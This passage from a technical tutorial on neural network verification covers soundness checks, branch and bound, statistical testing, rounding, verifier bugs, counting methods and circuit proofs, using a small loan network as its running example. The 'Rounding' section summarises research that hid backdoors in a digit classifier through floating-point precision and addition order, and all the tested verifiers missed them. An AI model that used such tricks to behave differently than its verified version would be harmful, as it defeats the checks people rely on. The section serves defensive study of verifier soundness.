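Neither search can succeed, which proves the claim. In the other direction, excluding 1001 from "a" gives "a and (b or c or not d)". Its alternatives are "a and b", "a and c" and "a and not d". Each has a lowest possible score of 2, so all three are under-approximations.

Splitting an under-approximation at an "and" doesn't work, because the parts may not be under-approximations themselves. For example, "a and (b or c)" is an under-approximation, but "a" alone fails on 1001 and "b or c" alone fails on 0100.

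Checking the pieces separately also helps when a verifier settles only some of them. Deleting every unsettled alternative from an under-approximation, or every unsettled condition from an over-approximation, leaves the approximation sound, though it may be looser than the original.

A verifier needs each piece in a format it can read. A range for each feature is easy to express, but the polytopes and interpolants of the earlier sections contain inequalities that combine several features. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's old specification language, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express such linear constraints. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can, and it also allows several networks in one query.

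### Ways to search

Enumeration runs the network on every input that could be a counterexample. For the over-approximation "a or (b and c)", those inputs are the 6 where the formula is false. At a million inputs per second, checking all combinations of 40 yes/no features would take almost 13 days, and 60 features would take over 36,000 years.

A SAT or SMT solver takes the network, the domain and the negated claim as one large formula. In a ReLU network, fixing each hidden unit as on or off leaves only linear inequalities to solve. If any combination of these states has a solution, it contains a counterexample, and if none does, the claim is true. The solver can rule out many combinations at once.

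Branch and bound instead divides the input domain, or the states of the hidden units, into parts and computes bounds on the score in each part. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a simple version for their solver JET:

1. Take a box of inputs and discard it if the bounds show that it contains no counterexample.
2. Otherwise run the network on the box's midpoint. If this is a counterexample, stop and report "sat".
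3. If the box is narrower than a chosen limit, set it aside as unknown. Otherwise halve its widest side and continue with both halves.

When no boxes remain, the answer is "unsat" if the program set none aside and "unknown" if it did.

For example, suppose a network has one input x from 0 to 2 and computes the score max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The output is yes when the score is at least 0.5, so the true set is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. To check whether "x ≤ 1.75" is an over-approximation, the program searches the box from 1.75 to 2. There the first unit's output is between 1.75 and 2 and the second's is between 0.75 and 1, so the score is between −0.25 and 0.5. A score of 0.5 would be a yes, so these bounds neither prove nor refute the claim. If the program splits the box in half, the upper bounds in the two halves are 0.375 and 0.25.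 Both are below 0.5, which proves the claim.

| Claimed over-approximation | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1.75 | proved | both halves have upper bounds below 0.5 |
| x ≤ 1.25 | refuted | the input 1.4375 has a score of 0.5625 |
| x ≤ 1.5 | unknown | the box next to 1.5 never gets an upper bound below 0.5 |

The third claim is true, but on a box from 1.5 to 1.5 + w, the interval calculation gives the score an upper bound of 0.5 + w, however small w is, because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently. A linear bound avoids this problem, because both units are on in this region and the score is exactly 2 − x.

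"Unknown" therefore gives no information about whether a claim is true. A verifier may also return "unknown", or no answer, because it runs out of time or memory. In the 2026 competition, the best verifiers combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics cards. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182.

### Simplified networks and spurious counterexamples

A proof based on bounds is valid because the bounds allow every real counterexample, so if they allow none, the network has none. But the bounds may also allow spurious counterexamples, which the network doesn't have.

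The same argument justifies replacing the network with a smaller one. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Build a simplified network that preserves every counterexample the original might have.
2. Search the simplified network. If it has no counterexample, the claim is true.
3. If the search finds one, run the original network on it. If it is also a counterexample there, the claim is false.
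4. If it is spurious, make the simplified network more accurate and search again.

In the loan example, setting d to 0 simplifies the condition to 2a + b + c ≥ 2. This is enough to prove that "a or b" is an over-approximation, because the simplified score is at most 1 when a and b are 0. For "d implies a", the search finds the counterexample 0111, but the original network refuses that input. Restoring the term −d makes the condition b + c − 1 ≥ 2 when a is 0 and d is 1, which is impossible, so the claim is true.

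A counterexample to an over-approximation is an input on which the original network outputs yes, so the simplified network must also output yes on every such input. For an under-approximation, the simplified network must output no wherever the original does, because a counterexample is an input on which the original outputs no. Setting d to 0 is therefore valid only when checking an over-approximation, and setting it to 1 is valid only when checking an under-approximation.

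CORA, the tool that Elboher and colleagues use for simplification, computes ranges that bound a network's outputs from both above and below. It merges hidden units whose outputs have similar limits. Suppose two units both have outputs between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. CORA can delete both units and add the range from 0.3 to 0.6 to the next layer's sum. The simplified network then returns a range of scores that contains the original network's score. If no score in that range violates the claim, the claim is true.

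### What 300 clean tests establish

When a verifier returns "unknown", random testing can still give a weaker guarantee. Suppose we draw test inputs from a distribution in which a share p of inputs are counterexamples. The probability that n independent inputs contain no counterexamples is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at least 1%, this probability is at most 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299.

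After about 300 tests without a counterexample, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs are counterexamples under the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. The 95% means that if the true share were 1% or more, at most one in twenty such series of tests would find no counterexample. For a smaller limit p, the required number of tests is about 3/p, so a limit of 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 tests.

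The calculation assumes that the formula was final before the tests began. If a test finds a counterexample and someone repairs the formula, they need a new sample to test the repaired version. The result also applies only to the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. For example, a random sample of last year's applicants may contain few people like next year's.

A limit of 1% can be far too weak when the network rarely outputs yes. For the 20-input threshold unit in the previous section, which accepts only 21 inputs, the formula "never true" has a 99.4% chance of passing 300 random tests as an over-approximation. If they can be sampled, random yes-inputs are a better test of an over-approximation, and random inputs where the formula is true are a better test of an under-approximation. The limit then applies to the share of yes-inputs that the over-approximation misses, or to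 the share of inputs accepted by the under-approximation that the network rejects.

An adversarial attack repeatedly changes an input to push the network towards a wrong output, and it often finds counterexamples that random tests miss. But its steps are not independent random samples, so a failed attack gives no such confidence figure. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to have 206 hidden counterexamples between them. Attacks with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps each did not find these. In one network, changing a counterexample's features by an average of at most 0.00026 restored the correct output, while the search region allowed changes of up to 0.5.

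### Proving the wrong statement

A proof can be correct but apply to a slightly different claim from the one intended. Suppose someone encodes the loan network's condition as "score > 2" instead of "score ≥ 2". This excludes the four of the eight approved applicants who score exactly 2, leaving only 1010, 1100, 1110 and 1111. These four all have a steady income, so a verifier would prove that "a" is an over-approximation, even though the real network approves applicant 0110, who has no steady income.

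Negation also turns strict inequalities into non-strict ones and vice versa. In the one-input example, the over-approximation "x ≤ 1.5" is false when x > 1.5. If the verifier searches x ≥ 1.5 instead, it can return x = 1.5 as a counterexample, even though the formula is true there, and so reject a true claim. Wrongly excluding a boundary point is more dangerous, because the verifier may miss the only counterexample.

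Whether a claim holds can also depend on how ties between classes are counted. Zhou and colleagues require the correct class to score strictly higher than every other, so a tie is a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) counts a tie for the highest score as a success. A proof that allows ties therefore does not show that the correct class scores strictly higher than the others.

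The encoded network may also differ from the deployed one. For example, the lender's software might divide ages by 100 before passing them to the network, while the specification uses ages in years. Running both versions on the same inputs can reveal such differences but cannot rule them out. A reported counterexample, by contrast, is easy to check by running the network on its input. The organizers of the 2026 competition did this and ignored the outputs that verifiers listed with their counterexamples.

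### Rounding

Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so a proof about exact real numbers may not apply to them. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of the 1 it gives in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues used such sums to hide a second behaviour, or backdoor, in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One version was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. Another version's accuracy on a graphics card rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the software processed ten images at a time instead of one, which changed the order of the additions. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest of three order-based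 backdoors.

Some of these verifiers allow for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the resulting range always contains the exact score. But Szász and colleagues prove that a range computed by adding numbers in one order may not contain the result of adding them in another. If the deployed network always uses a known order and precision, a verifier can compute a valid range by using the same ones, but on many systems the order can vary between runs.

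These networks were built as attacks, so they do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied both kinds of network. He used a formally verified program that computes with exact fractions and certifies that every input within a given distance of an image gets the same class. Each certificate is an under-approximation. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, his search over ordinary images found none.

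He then added a large constant, between one and four million, to each unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This hardly changes the outputs in exact arithmetic, but it makes rounding errors far larger. The search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates for test images at the usual distances. The 370 are 7.9% of that network's certificates, and the search may have missed others.

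A safety margin solves this problem if one can bound the rounding error. Suppose the output is yes when the score is at least 0, and the exact and rounded scores differ by at most δ everywhere in D. For an under-approximation, one proves that the exact score is at least δ wherever the formula is true, so the rounded score is at least 0 there. For an over-approximation, one proves that the exact score is below −δ wherever the formula is false.

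Murray's own certifier computes such a margin for the whole region around an image. On MNIST digits, this lowered the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, and measuring the rounding errors with a 64-bit copy of the network raised it to 32.95%. With 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier could not certify any images. A proof assistant checked the underlying theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

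Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers, each run on 912 tasks. Without special models of mathematical functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but it ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but wrongly refuted 121 true claims. PeSCo accepted 10 false claims, which is a more dangerous error than refuting true ones.

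Rounding also complicates counterexamples near the decision boundary. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the original specification exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives points, but its result no longer counts against another tool's proof.

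### Errors in verifiers

A verifier can also return "unsat" because of a programming error. Zhou and colleagues used their hidden counterexamples to find such errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library that computes bounds. Its code for layers that average blocks of neighbouring values worked only if the blocks did not overlap or leave gaps. Otherwise, it gave wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown.

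Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence when they share code. On one of the affected networks, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" a claim with a known counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this benchmark in which every claim is false, so any "unsat" result probably indicates a bug.

Attacks can hide errors of this kind, because many verifiers run an attack first and start the proof only if it finds nothing. Tsao and Talbot switched the attacks off and tested five verifiers on nine claims. On two claims for which other verifiers found counterexamples, α,β-CROWN on an ordinary processor and PyRAT on a graphics card both returned "unsat". With its usual settings, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, which JET controls by rounding its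 bounds outward. JET gave no wrong answers but settled only two of the nine claims within five minutes.

The 2026 competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Its report lists 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. These counts include correct "sat" results reported without a valid counterexample, so they don't measure the number of false proofs. They also don't include every false proof, because the correct answer is often unknown and a false "unsat" goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

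### Certificates and checked rules

Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network once, but checking an "unsat" answer requires a proof certificate. Marabou can produce this certificate as a tree that branches wherever the verifier split the problem into cases. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units.

Existing certificates did not cover simplified networks, so Elboher and colleagues propose a certificate in two parts. One part proves that the simplified network has no counterexample, and the other proves that this means the original network has none either. The method runs an ordinary verifier first and produces a certificate only if the answer is "unsat", so it doesn't write proofs for simplified networks that turn out to be too coarse. They expect the certificates to be smaller because the simplified networks are smaller, but they present the method as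 work in progress and have not yet evaluated it. Requiring certificates for "unsat" answers is a long-term goal of the competition.

A certificate covers a single answer. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) instead check the mathematical rules a verifier uses to compute bounds, for networks of any structure. Their tool, ProveSound, takes a short description of these rules and uses an SMT solver to look for a case where a rule gives a wrong bound.

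For example, a solver can prove that the upper line for an unstable ReLU unit, u(z − l)/(u − l), is never below the unit's output, for all permitted values of l, u and z at once. If someone wrote uz/(u − l) by mistake, the solver could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the bound is 0.5 but the unit's output is 1.

ProveSound checks the description of the rules, not the verifier's production code, so it would miss the error that Zhou and colleagues found in the shared library if the description handled overlapping blocks correctly. A certificate could reveal that error if the checking program does not use the same library. Neither method can detect a wrongly encoded threshold, and neither covers rounding in the deployed network unless the proved statement includes it.

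### Checklist for a stated guarantee

A published guarantee should include each of the following. The right-hand column gives the entries for "a or (b and c)".

| What to state | Entry for the loan example |
|---|---|
| The network, its version and how software prepares the inputs | one unit with the score 2a + b + c − d, no preparation |
| The output rule, including ties | yes when the score is at least 2 |
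| The domain D | all 16 combinations of 0 and 1 |
| The formula, the set it approximates and the direction | "a or (b and c)" over-approximates the approved applicants |
| The counterexample query, with strict and non-strict inequalities | score at least 2 and formula false |
| The answer for each piece, including "unknown" | "a or b" and "a or c" both proved |
| The arithmetic that the proof covers | small whole numbers, which floating-point arithmetic adds exactly in any order |
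| The verifier, its version and settings, and any certificate | two calculations by hand, which anyone can repeat |
| For tests without a proof: the distribution, the sample size, the number of counterexamples and the confidence | not needed |

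## Measuring how far the formula over-counts or under-counts

A proof of soundness does not show how informative a formula is. That depends on its slack, the inputs it wrongly adds or misses.

### Bracketing the true count

The number of inputs on which an under-approximation is true is a lower bound on the number on which the network is true, and an over-approximation's count is an upper bound. In the loan example, the under-approximation is true on 6 inputs, the network on 8, and the over-approximation on 10.

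Suppose the lender knows that the under-approximation accepts 6 applicants and the over-approximation accepts 10, but not that the network approves 8. If the network approves N applicants, the over-approximation wrongly adds 10 − N and the under-approximation misses N − 6. These errors add up to 4 for any N, so neither formula is wrong on more than 4 applicants. The network also approves at least 6/10 of the applicants the over-approximation accepts, and the under-approximation covers at least 6/10 of the network's approvals. The actual shares are 8/10 and 6/8.

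| Domain | Under-approximation | Network | Over-approximation | Guaranteed limit on each slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all inputs | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| d = 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| d = 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The bracket runs from 3 to 5 for both values of d, so it does not show that the over-approximation is exact when d is 0 and the under-approximation is exact when d is 1. To find out, the lender can run the network on the 4 of 16 inputs where the two formulas disagree. In a large domain, the lender can run it on a sample of those inputs. If the formulas disagree on 4% of all inputs, an error of 5 percentage points in the sampled share of yes-inputs changes the estimate for the whole domain by only 0.2 percentage points.

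The bracket is only useful if we can count the inputs that make each formula true. This is easy for decision diagrams but can take exponential time for an arbitrary propositional formula.

### When yes is rare

If a network outputs yes on 1% of inputs and an over-approximation accepts 3%, the two disagree on 2% of inputs. The formula's fidelity is therefore 98%, but the network outputs no on two thirds of the inputs the formula accepts.

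Precision is only 1/3 for this over-approximation, which shows the problem. The corresponding measure for an under-approximation is recall. PREMAP reports coverage, which equals recall for an under-approximation and 1 divided by precision for an over-approximation, so coverage for this over-approximation would be 300%.

De Colnet and Mengel point out that the "weak" error, the probability of disagreement on a random input, depends on the input encoding. The formula "a" disagrees with the loan network on 2 of 16 inputs. Suppose the lender's software adds three yes/no inputs computed from the original four, and both the network and the formula count impossible combinations as no. They then disagree on 2 of 128 inputs, so the weak error falls from 12.5% to 1.6%. The "strong" error, which divides the number of disagreements by the network's 8 yes-inputs, stays at 25%.

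Whether a short formula exists can also depend on the choice of error measure. De Colnet and Mengel use error-correcting codes to construct functions for which the formula that is always false has a tiny weak error. For these functions, any formula with a small strong error has exponential size if it is in d-DNNF, a class of formulas whose satisfying inputs are easy to count.

### Counts, volumes and probabilities

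Counting works when inputs take finitely many values. For real-valued inputs, volume replaces the count, which assumes a uniform distribution over the domain. Inputs in practice are rarely uniform, and a formula's slack can change considerably under another distribution.

Suppose a, b and c are each 1 for half of the applicants, independently of each other and of d. The share with a missed payment then determines how loose each formula is:

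| Share with a missed payment | Under-approximation | Network | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 40% | 62.5% |

If 10% of applicants have missed a payment, the over-approximation is nearly exact, while the under-approximation misses more than a third of the approvals. At 90%, the under-approximation is tighter. In every row, the true figure lies between the two approximations, because soundness applies to each input separately.

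The lender may know the distribution only roughly. If between 5% and 20% of applicants have missed a payment, the network approves between 57.5% and 61.25% of all applicants. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives a method for passing such partial knowledge through the layers of a network. The method starts from intervals with probabilities attached and incomplete information about how the features depend on each other, and it produces sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output meets a linear condition. It has not yet been implemented, so nobody knows how tight these bounds are in practice.

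### Counting with a verifier

A verifier reports whether a counterexample exists, but not how many there are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the counting version of this task. Their networks have a safety requirement, and the goal is to count the inputs in the domain that violate it. Dividing by the number of inputs in the domain gives the violation rate. The same method counts yes-inputs for any output condition:

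1. Use a verifier to search the domain for a yes-input. If there is none, the count is 0.
2. Otherwise search for a no-input. If there is none, every input counts.
3. If both exist, halve the domain and repeat the procedure on each half.

For the loan network, we can split the inputs on a, b, c and d in that order. If we stop early, the parts that contain only yes-inputs form an under-approximation. Adding the undecided parts to these gives an over-approximation.

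| Splits completed | Inputs certain to get a yes | Inputs that may get a yes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 16 |
| a, b | 4 | 12 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 10 |
| a, b, c, d | 8 | 8 |

After the splits on a, b and c, the two formulas are "a and (b or c)" and "a or (b and c)". The complete count takes 26 searches, more than the 16 runs needed to try every input on the network. Splitting is worthwhile only when a verifier can settle large parts of the domain at once.

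For real-valued inputs, Marzari and colleagues use a grid. In their example with two inputs from 0 to 1, a grid with two decimal places has 10,201 points, of which 8,951 (87.7%) violate the requirement. They consider the grid optional if the verifier can handle continuous inputs. But however many times a box crossed by a slanting decision boundary is halved, some of the smaller boxes still cross the boundary, so without a grid the exact procedure would usually never finish.

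Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy an arbitrary propositional formula. Their proof turns a formula into a ReLU network with 0/1 inputs. A clause such as "x or y or z" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z), which is 1 if any of the three inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the n clause values, so it outputs n on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula, and counting those inputs counts the formula's solutions.

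### An approximate counter

Because exact counting quickly becomes impractical, Marzari and colleagues also give a randomized method called CountingProVe. One round works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs from the domain and keep those where the network outputs yes.
2. Cut the domain at their median along one feature, so that each part contains about half of them.
3. Toss a coin to decide which part to keep.
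4. After s such cuts, count the yes-inputs in the remaining part exactly and multiply by 2^(s−β), where β is a small positive number.

After t rounds, the method returns the smallest result as a lower bound. A yes-input survives s coin tosses with probability 2^(−s), so multiplying the final count by 2^s gives the true count on average, however uneven the cuts are. Each round also multiplies by 2^(−β), so its result is too high only if the count scaled by 2^s exceeds 2^β times its average. Because the count is never negative, Markov's inequality limits the probability of this to at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t results is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt).

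In the loan example, a cut on a leaves either 1 or 7 yes-inputs. Doubling gives 2 or 14, which average 8. A cut on b leaves 3 or 5, which double to 6 or 10. After many rounds, the smallest result would be about 2 with the first cut and 6 with the second. Uneven cuts loosen the bound without making it less reliable.

Applying the method to the no-inputs and subtracting the result from the total gives an upper bound. The experiments used β = 0.02 and t = 350 rounds, so each bound fails with probability at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. Marzari and colleagues claim at least 99% confidence for the whole interval, but the two failure probabilities add up to about 1.6%, so the proof supports only 98.4%. About 383 rounds would be enough for 99%.

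The tests used small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and networks from ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The requirement is that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

| Network | Inputs | Exact violation rate | Time | Interval from CountingProVe | Time |
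|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| small | 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| small | 5 | none | 24 h limit | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| small | 10 | none | 24 h limit | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | none | 24 h limit | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | none | 24 h limit | 0% to 2.54% | 245 min |

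Fewer rounds save time but widen the interval. For the network with a rate of 55.22%, five rounds with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds and gave an interval from 19.39% to 84.35%.

An interval about three percentage points wide is useful when the rate is near 50%, but for ACAS Xu 2.1 the upper end is 11 times the lower end. For ACAS Xu 3.3, an ordinary verifier proved in 74 seconds that there are no violations.

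Plain random sampling looks like a better way to estimate a violation rate than CountingProVe, and it does much better on ACAS Xu 2.1. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) ran this network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds, on different hardware, and found a violation rate of 0.75%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the true rate is then between 0.58% and 0.92% with 99% confidence. CountingProVe has no advantage for very rare violations either, because its lower bound is zero if any of the 350 final parts contains no violations.

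### Listing safe regions

A violation rate does not show where the violations are, so *Enumerating Safe Regions* (Marzari and colleagues) presents ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes it labels safe. Joining these boxes with "or" gives a candidate under-approximation of the safe inputs.

The method runs the network on n random inputs from a box. It labels the box safe if all n outputs are safe, and unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and tests each half, repeating this until the boxes reach a minimum size. It leaves boxes that are still undecided at that size out of the list.

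The guarantee uses the same calculation as the one for 300 clean tests. If more than a share 1 − R of a box is unsafe, the probability that n samples are all safe is below Rⁿ. With m boxes, the probability that every label is accurate to within a share 1 − R is at least (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ. Marzari and colleagues chose R = 99.5% and an overall confidence of 99.9%. This takes about 3,250 samples per box for up to 10,000 boxes, and they used 3,500.

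The list of "safe" boxes is not a sound under-approximation, because the proved theorem covers the sampling procedure and not the safety of each box. Up to 0.5% of each box may consist of violations, and there is a 0.1% chance that some box contains more.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share labelled safe | Time | Safe share by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1%, exact count |
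| robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59%, sampling |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25%, sampling |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100%, sampling |

The 0.5% allowance matters when violations are rare. On ACAS Xu 2.1, 0.5% of the area labelled safe is 0.49% of the domain, while all violations make up about 0.75% of it. The guarantee would hold even if almost two thirds of the violations were in "safe" boxes. Running a verifier on each of the 2,462 boxes and keeping only those it proves safe would produce a sound under-approximation. Marzari and colleagues did use a verifier to confirm that ACAS Xu 3.3 is safe on the whole domain.

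They also give a lower bound on how much of the safe set the list covers. If the d-dimensional safe set can be cut into boxes with sides at least k times the minimum side length, the list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it. For k = 10, this bound is 64% with two inputs but less than 1% with 22.

This coverage guarantee requires the smallest box to fill more than a fraction 1 − R of the domain. Otherwise, the method can miss a small safe area inside a large box whose samples are all unsafe. The experiments allowed up to 18 halvings, so boxes could be as small as 1/262,144 of the domain, well below the 1 − R threshold of 1/200. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the reported settings, and the evidence for good coverage is the comparison in the table.

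*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) aims for shorter lists of regions. Its method, RF-ProVe, trains randomized decision trees to propose regions, then refines the regions with new samples. It limits the share of wrong inputs in each region and the share of the true set that the regions miss, but both guarantees are again statistical.

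### Proving a minimum share

Some properties are claims about the share of inputs for which a network's output meets a condition. Zhang and colleagues define such a quantitative property by an input region I, an output condition O and a share p. The property holds if the output meets O on at least a share p of I's volume.

As in the parking task, only an under-approximation can prove such a property, because part of an over-approximation may lie outside the true set. But an over-approximation can refute the property if its volume is less than p times that of I. With equal weight on all 16 loan inputs, the under-approximation contains 6 of them (37.5%), which proves that the network approves at least 35%. The over-approximation contains 10 (62.5%), which refutes the claim that the network approves at least 70%. Neither formula proves or refutes the claim that it approves at least 50%, although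 that claim is true.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure refines an under-approximation until its volume reaches the target. It returns "false" only when it has split every unstable ReLU unit and the volume is still too small. An over-approximation could refute some claims much earlier, and both PREMAP and its successor in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* can compute one.

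They tested three claims with p = 90%:

| Task | Required output | Share reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding aircraft collisions | "clear of conflict" | 90.8% | 5.6 s |
| balancing a pole on a cart | push left | 90.0% | 12.1 s |
| landing on the moon | fire the main engine | 90.0% | 429.5 s |

The soundness proof assumes that the procedure computes the formula's exact volume, but the published algorithm estimates it from samples. Here the volume is part of the claim, so an overestimate can lead the procedure to accept a false claim as proved. With 10,000 samples, for example, an estimate of 90.0% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. Proving the last two claims would require computing the polytopes' volumes exactly or bounding them from below.

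Sampling can also miss gaps in a formula that appears to cover everything. On one region around a digit image, the verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered every sampled point. This shows that the network classifies nearly the whole region correctly, but a counterexample could still lie in such a gap.

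## Formulas for the parts of a network

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently. Both of these networks agree with the loan network on all 16 inputs:

| | Hidden units | Output is yes when |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | u is 1 when 2a + b + c ≥ 2, and v is 1 when 2a + b + c ≥ 3 | u + v − d ≥ 1 |
| Network 2 | p is 1 when b + c − d ≥ 2, and q is 1 when 3a + b + c − d ≥ 3 | p + q ≥ 1 |

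The formula "(a and (b or c or not d)) or (b and c and not d)" is exact for both networks. It also describes how Network 2 works, because q computes "a and (b or c or not d)", p computes "b and c and not d", and the output unit joins them with "or". No unit in Network 1 computes either part.

For Network 1, "(u and not d) or v" looks like a better description, and it gives the right output on all 16 inputs. But v is never 1 unless u is also 1, so we have to intervene to see what the output unit does when v is 1 and u is 0. On input 1101, u, v and d are all 1 and the network outputs yes. If we then set u to 0, its value on input 0000, the formula is still true, but the sum falls to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and the network outputs no. The formula "at least two of u, v and not d are true" predicts the output for all eight combinations of u, v and d.

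To make a claim about the mechanism, we therefore have to state which components correspond to which parts of the formula. Each part must match its component, and replacing a component's value must change the output as the formula predicts. We can prove this for Network 1 by trying every case, but for large networks researchers usually test a sample.

Trained networks that behave the same can also differ internally. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 were 100% accurate. They then replaced the values of some hidden units with those from another sequence and checked whether the output matched the answer for that other sequence. The smallest set of units that achieved this more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in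 one.

### Circuits with proved agreement

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which algorithm a trained network carries out. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that is enough to produce some behaviour. To test a circuit, they fix all other components at chosen values, such as zero or each component's average, which is known as patching. They then compare the circuit's output with the network's, usually on a sample of inputs.

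Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a verifier and define three kinds of guarantee:

| Guarantee | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | on every input in a continuous region, the circuit's scores differ from the network's by at most δ, with the other components fixed at chosen values | proved, within a tolerance |
| Patching robustness | on each input in a finite list, the scores differ by at most δ, even if the other components take the values they have on any input in a continuous region | proved, within a tolerance |
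| Minimality | removing components from the circuit would break the agreement | exact, if every check gives the right answer |

For input robustness, the verifier bounds the difference between the scores of the network and a copy of the circuit, which are joined into one larger network with shared inputs. For patching robustness, the network and the circuit have separate inputs, and the network supplies the values for the components outside the circuit.

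The tolerance δ allows errors in both directions, but shifting the threshold by δ gives one-sided formulas, as the safety margin for rounding errors does. If the network outputs yes when its score is at least t, "the circuit's score is at least t + δ" is an under-approximation and "the circuit's score is at least t − δ" is an over-approximation.

In the loan example, we can leave out the term −d and patch d with a constant, and the choice of constant affects how tight the formulas are. Fixing d at 0 gives the circuit a score of 2a + b + c, which differs from the network's by at most 1. The over-approximation is 2a + b + c ≥ 1, or "a or b or c", which is true on 14 inputs. Fixing d at 0.5 makes the difference always 0.5, so the over-approximation becomes "a or (b and c)" and the under-approximation becomes "a and (b or c)".

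### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues use a network to distinguish four kinds of minimality. The network combines six units by exclusive or (XOR), so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The units are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, and v6 = 0. The two equal pairs cancel out and v6 has no effect, so the network's output is x2.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
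|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some particular unit breaks the agreement | v1 to v5 |
| locally minimal | removing any single unit breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of units breaks it | v2, v4 |
| cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit agrees with the network | v1 |

The circuit v1, v2, v3 is only locally minimal because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is correct by itself.

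The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal that the verifier can prove safe. Repeating this until no single removal succeeds gives a locally minimal circuit. The number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search reduces this to a logarithmic number but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

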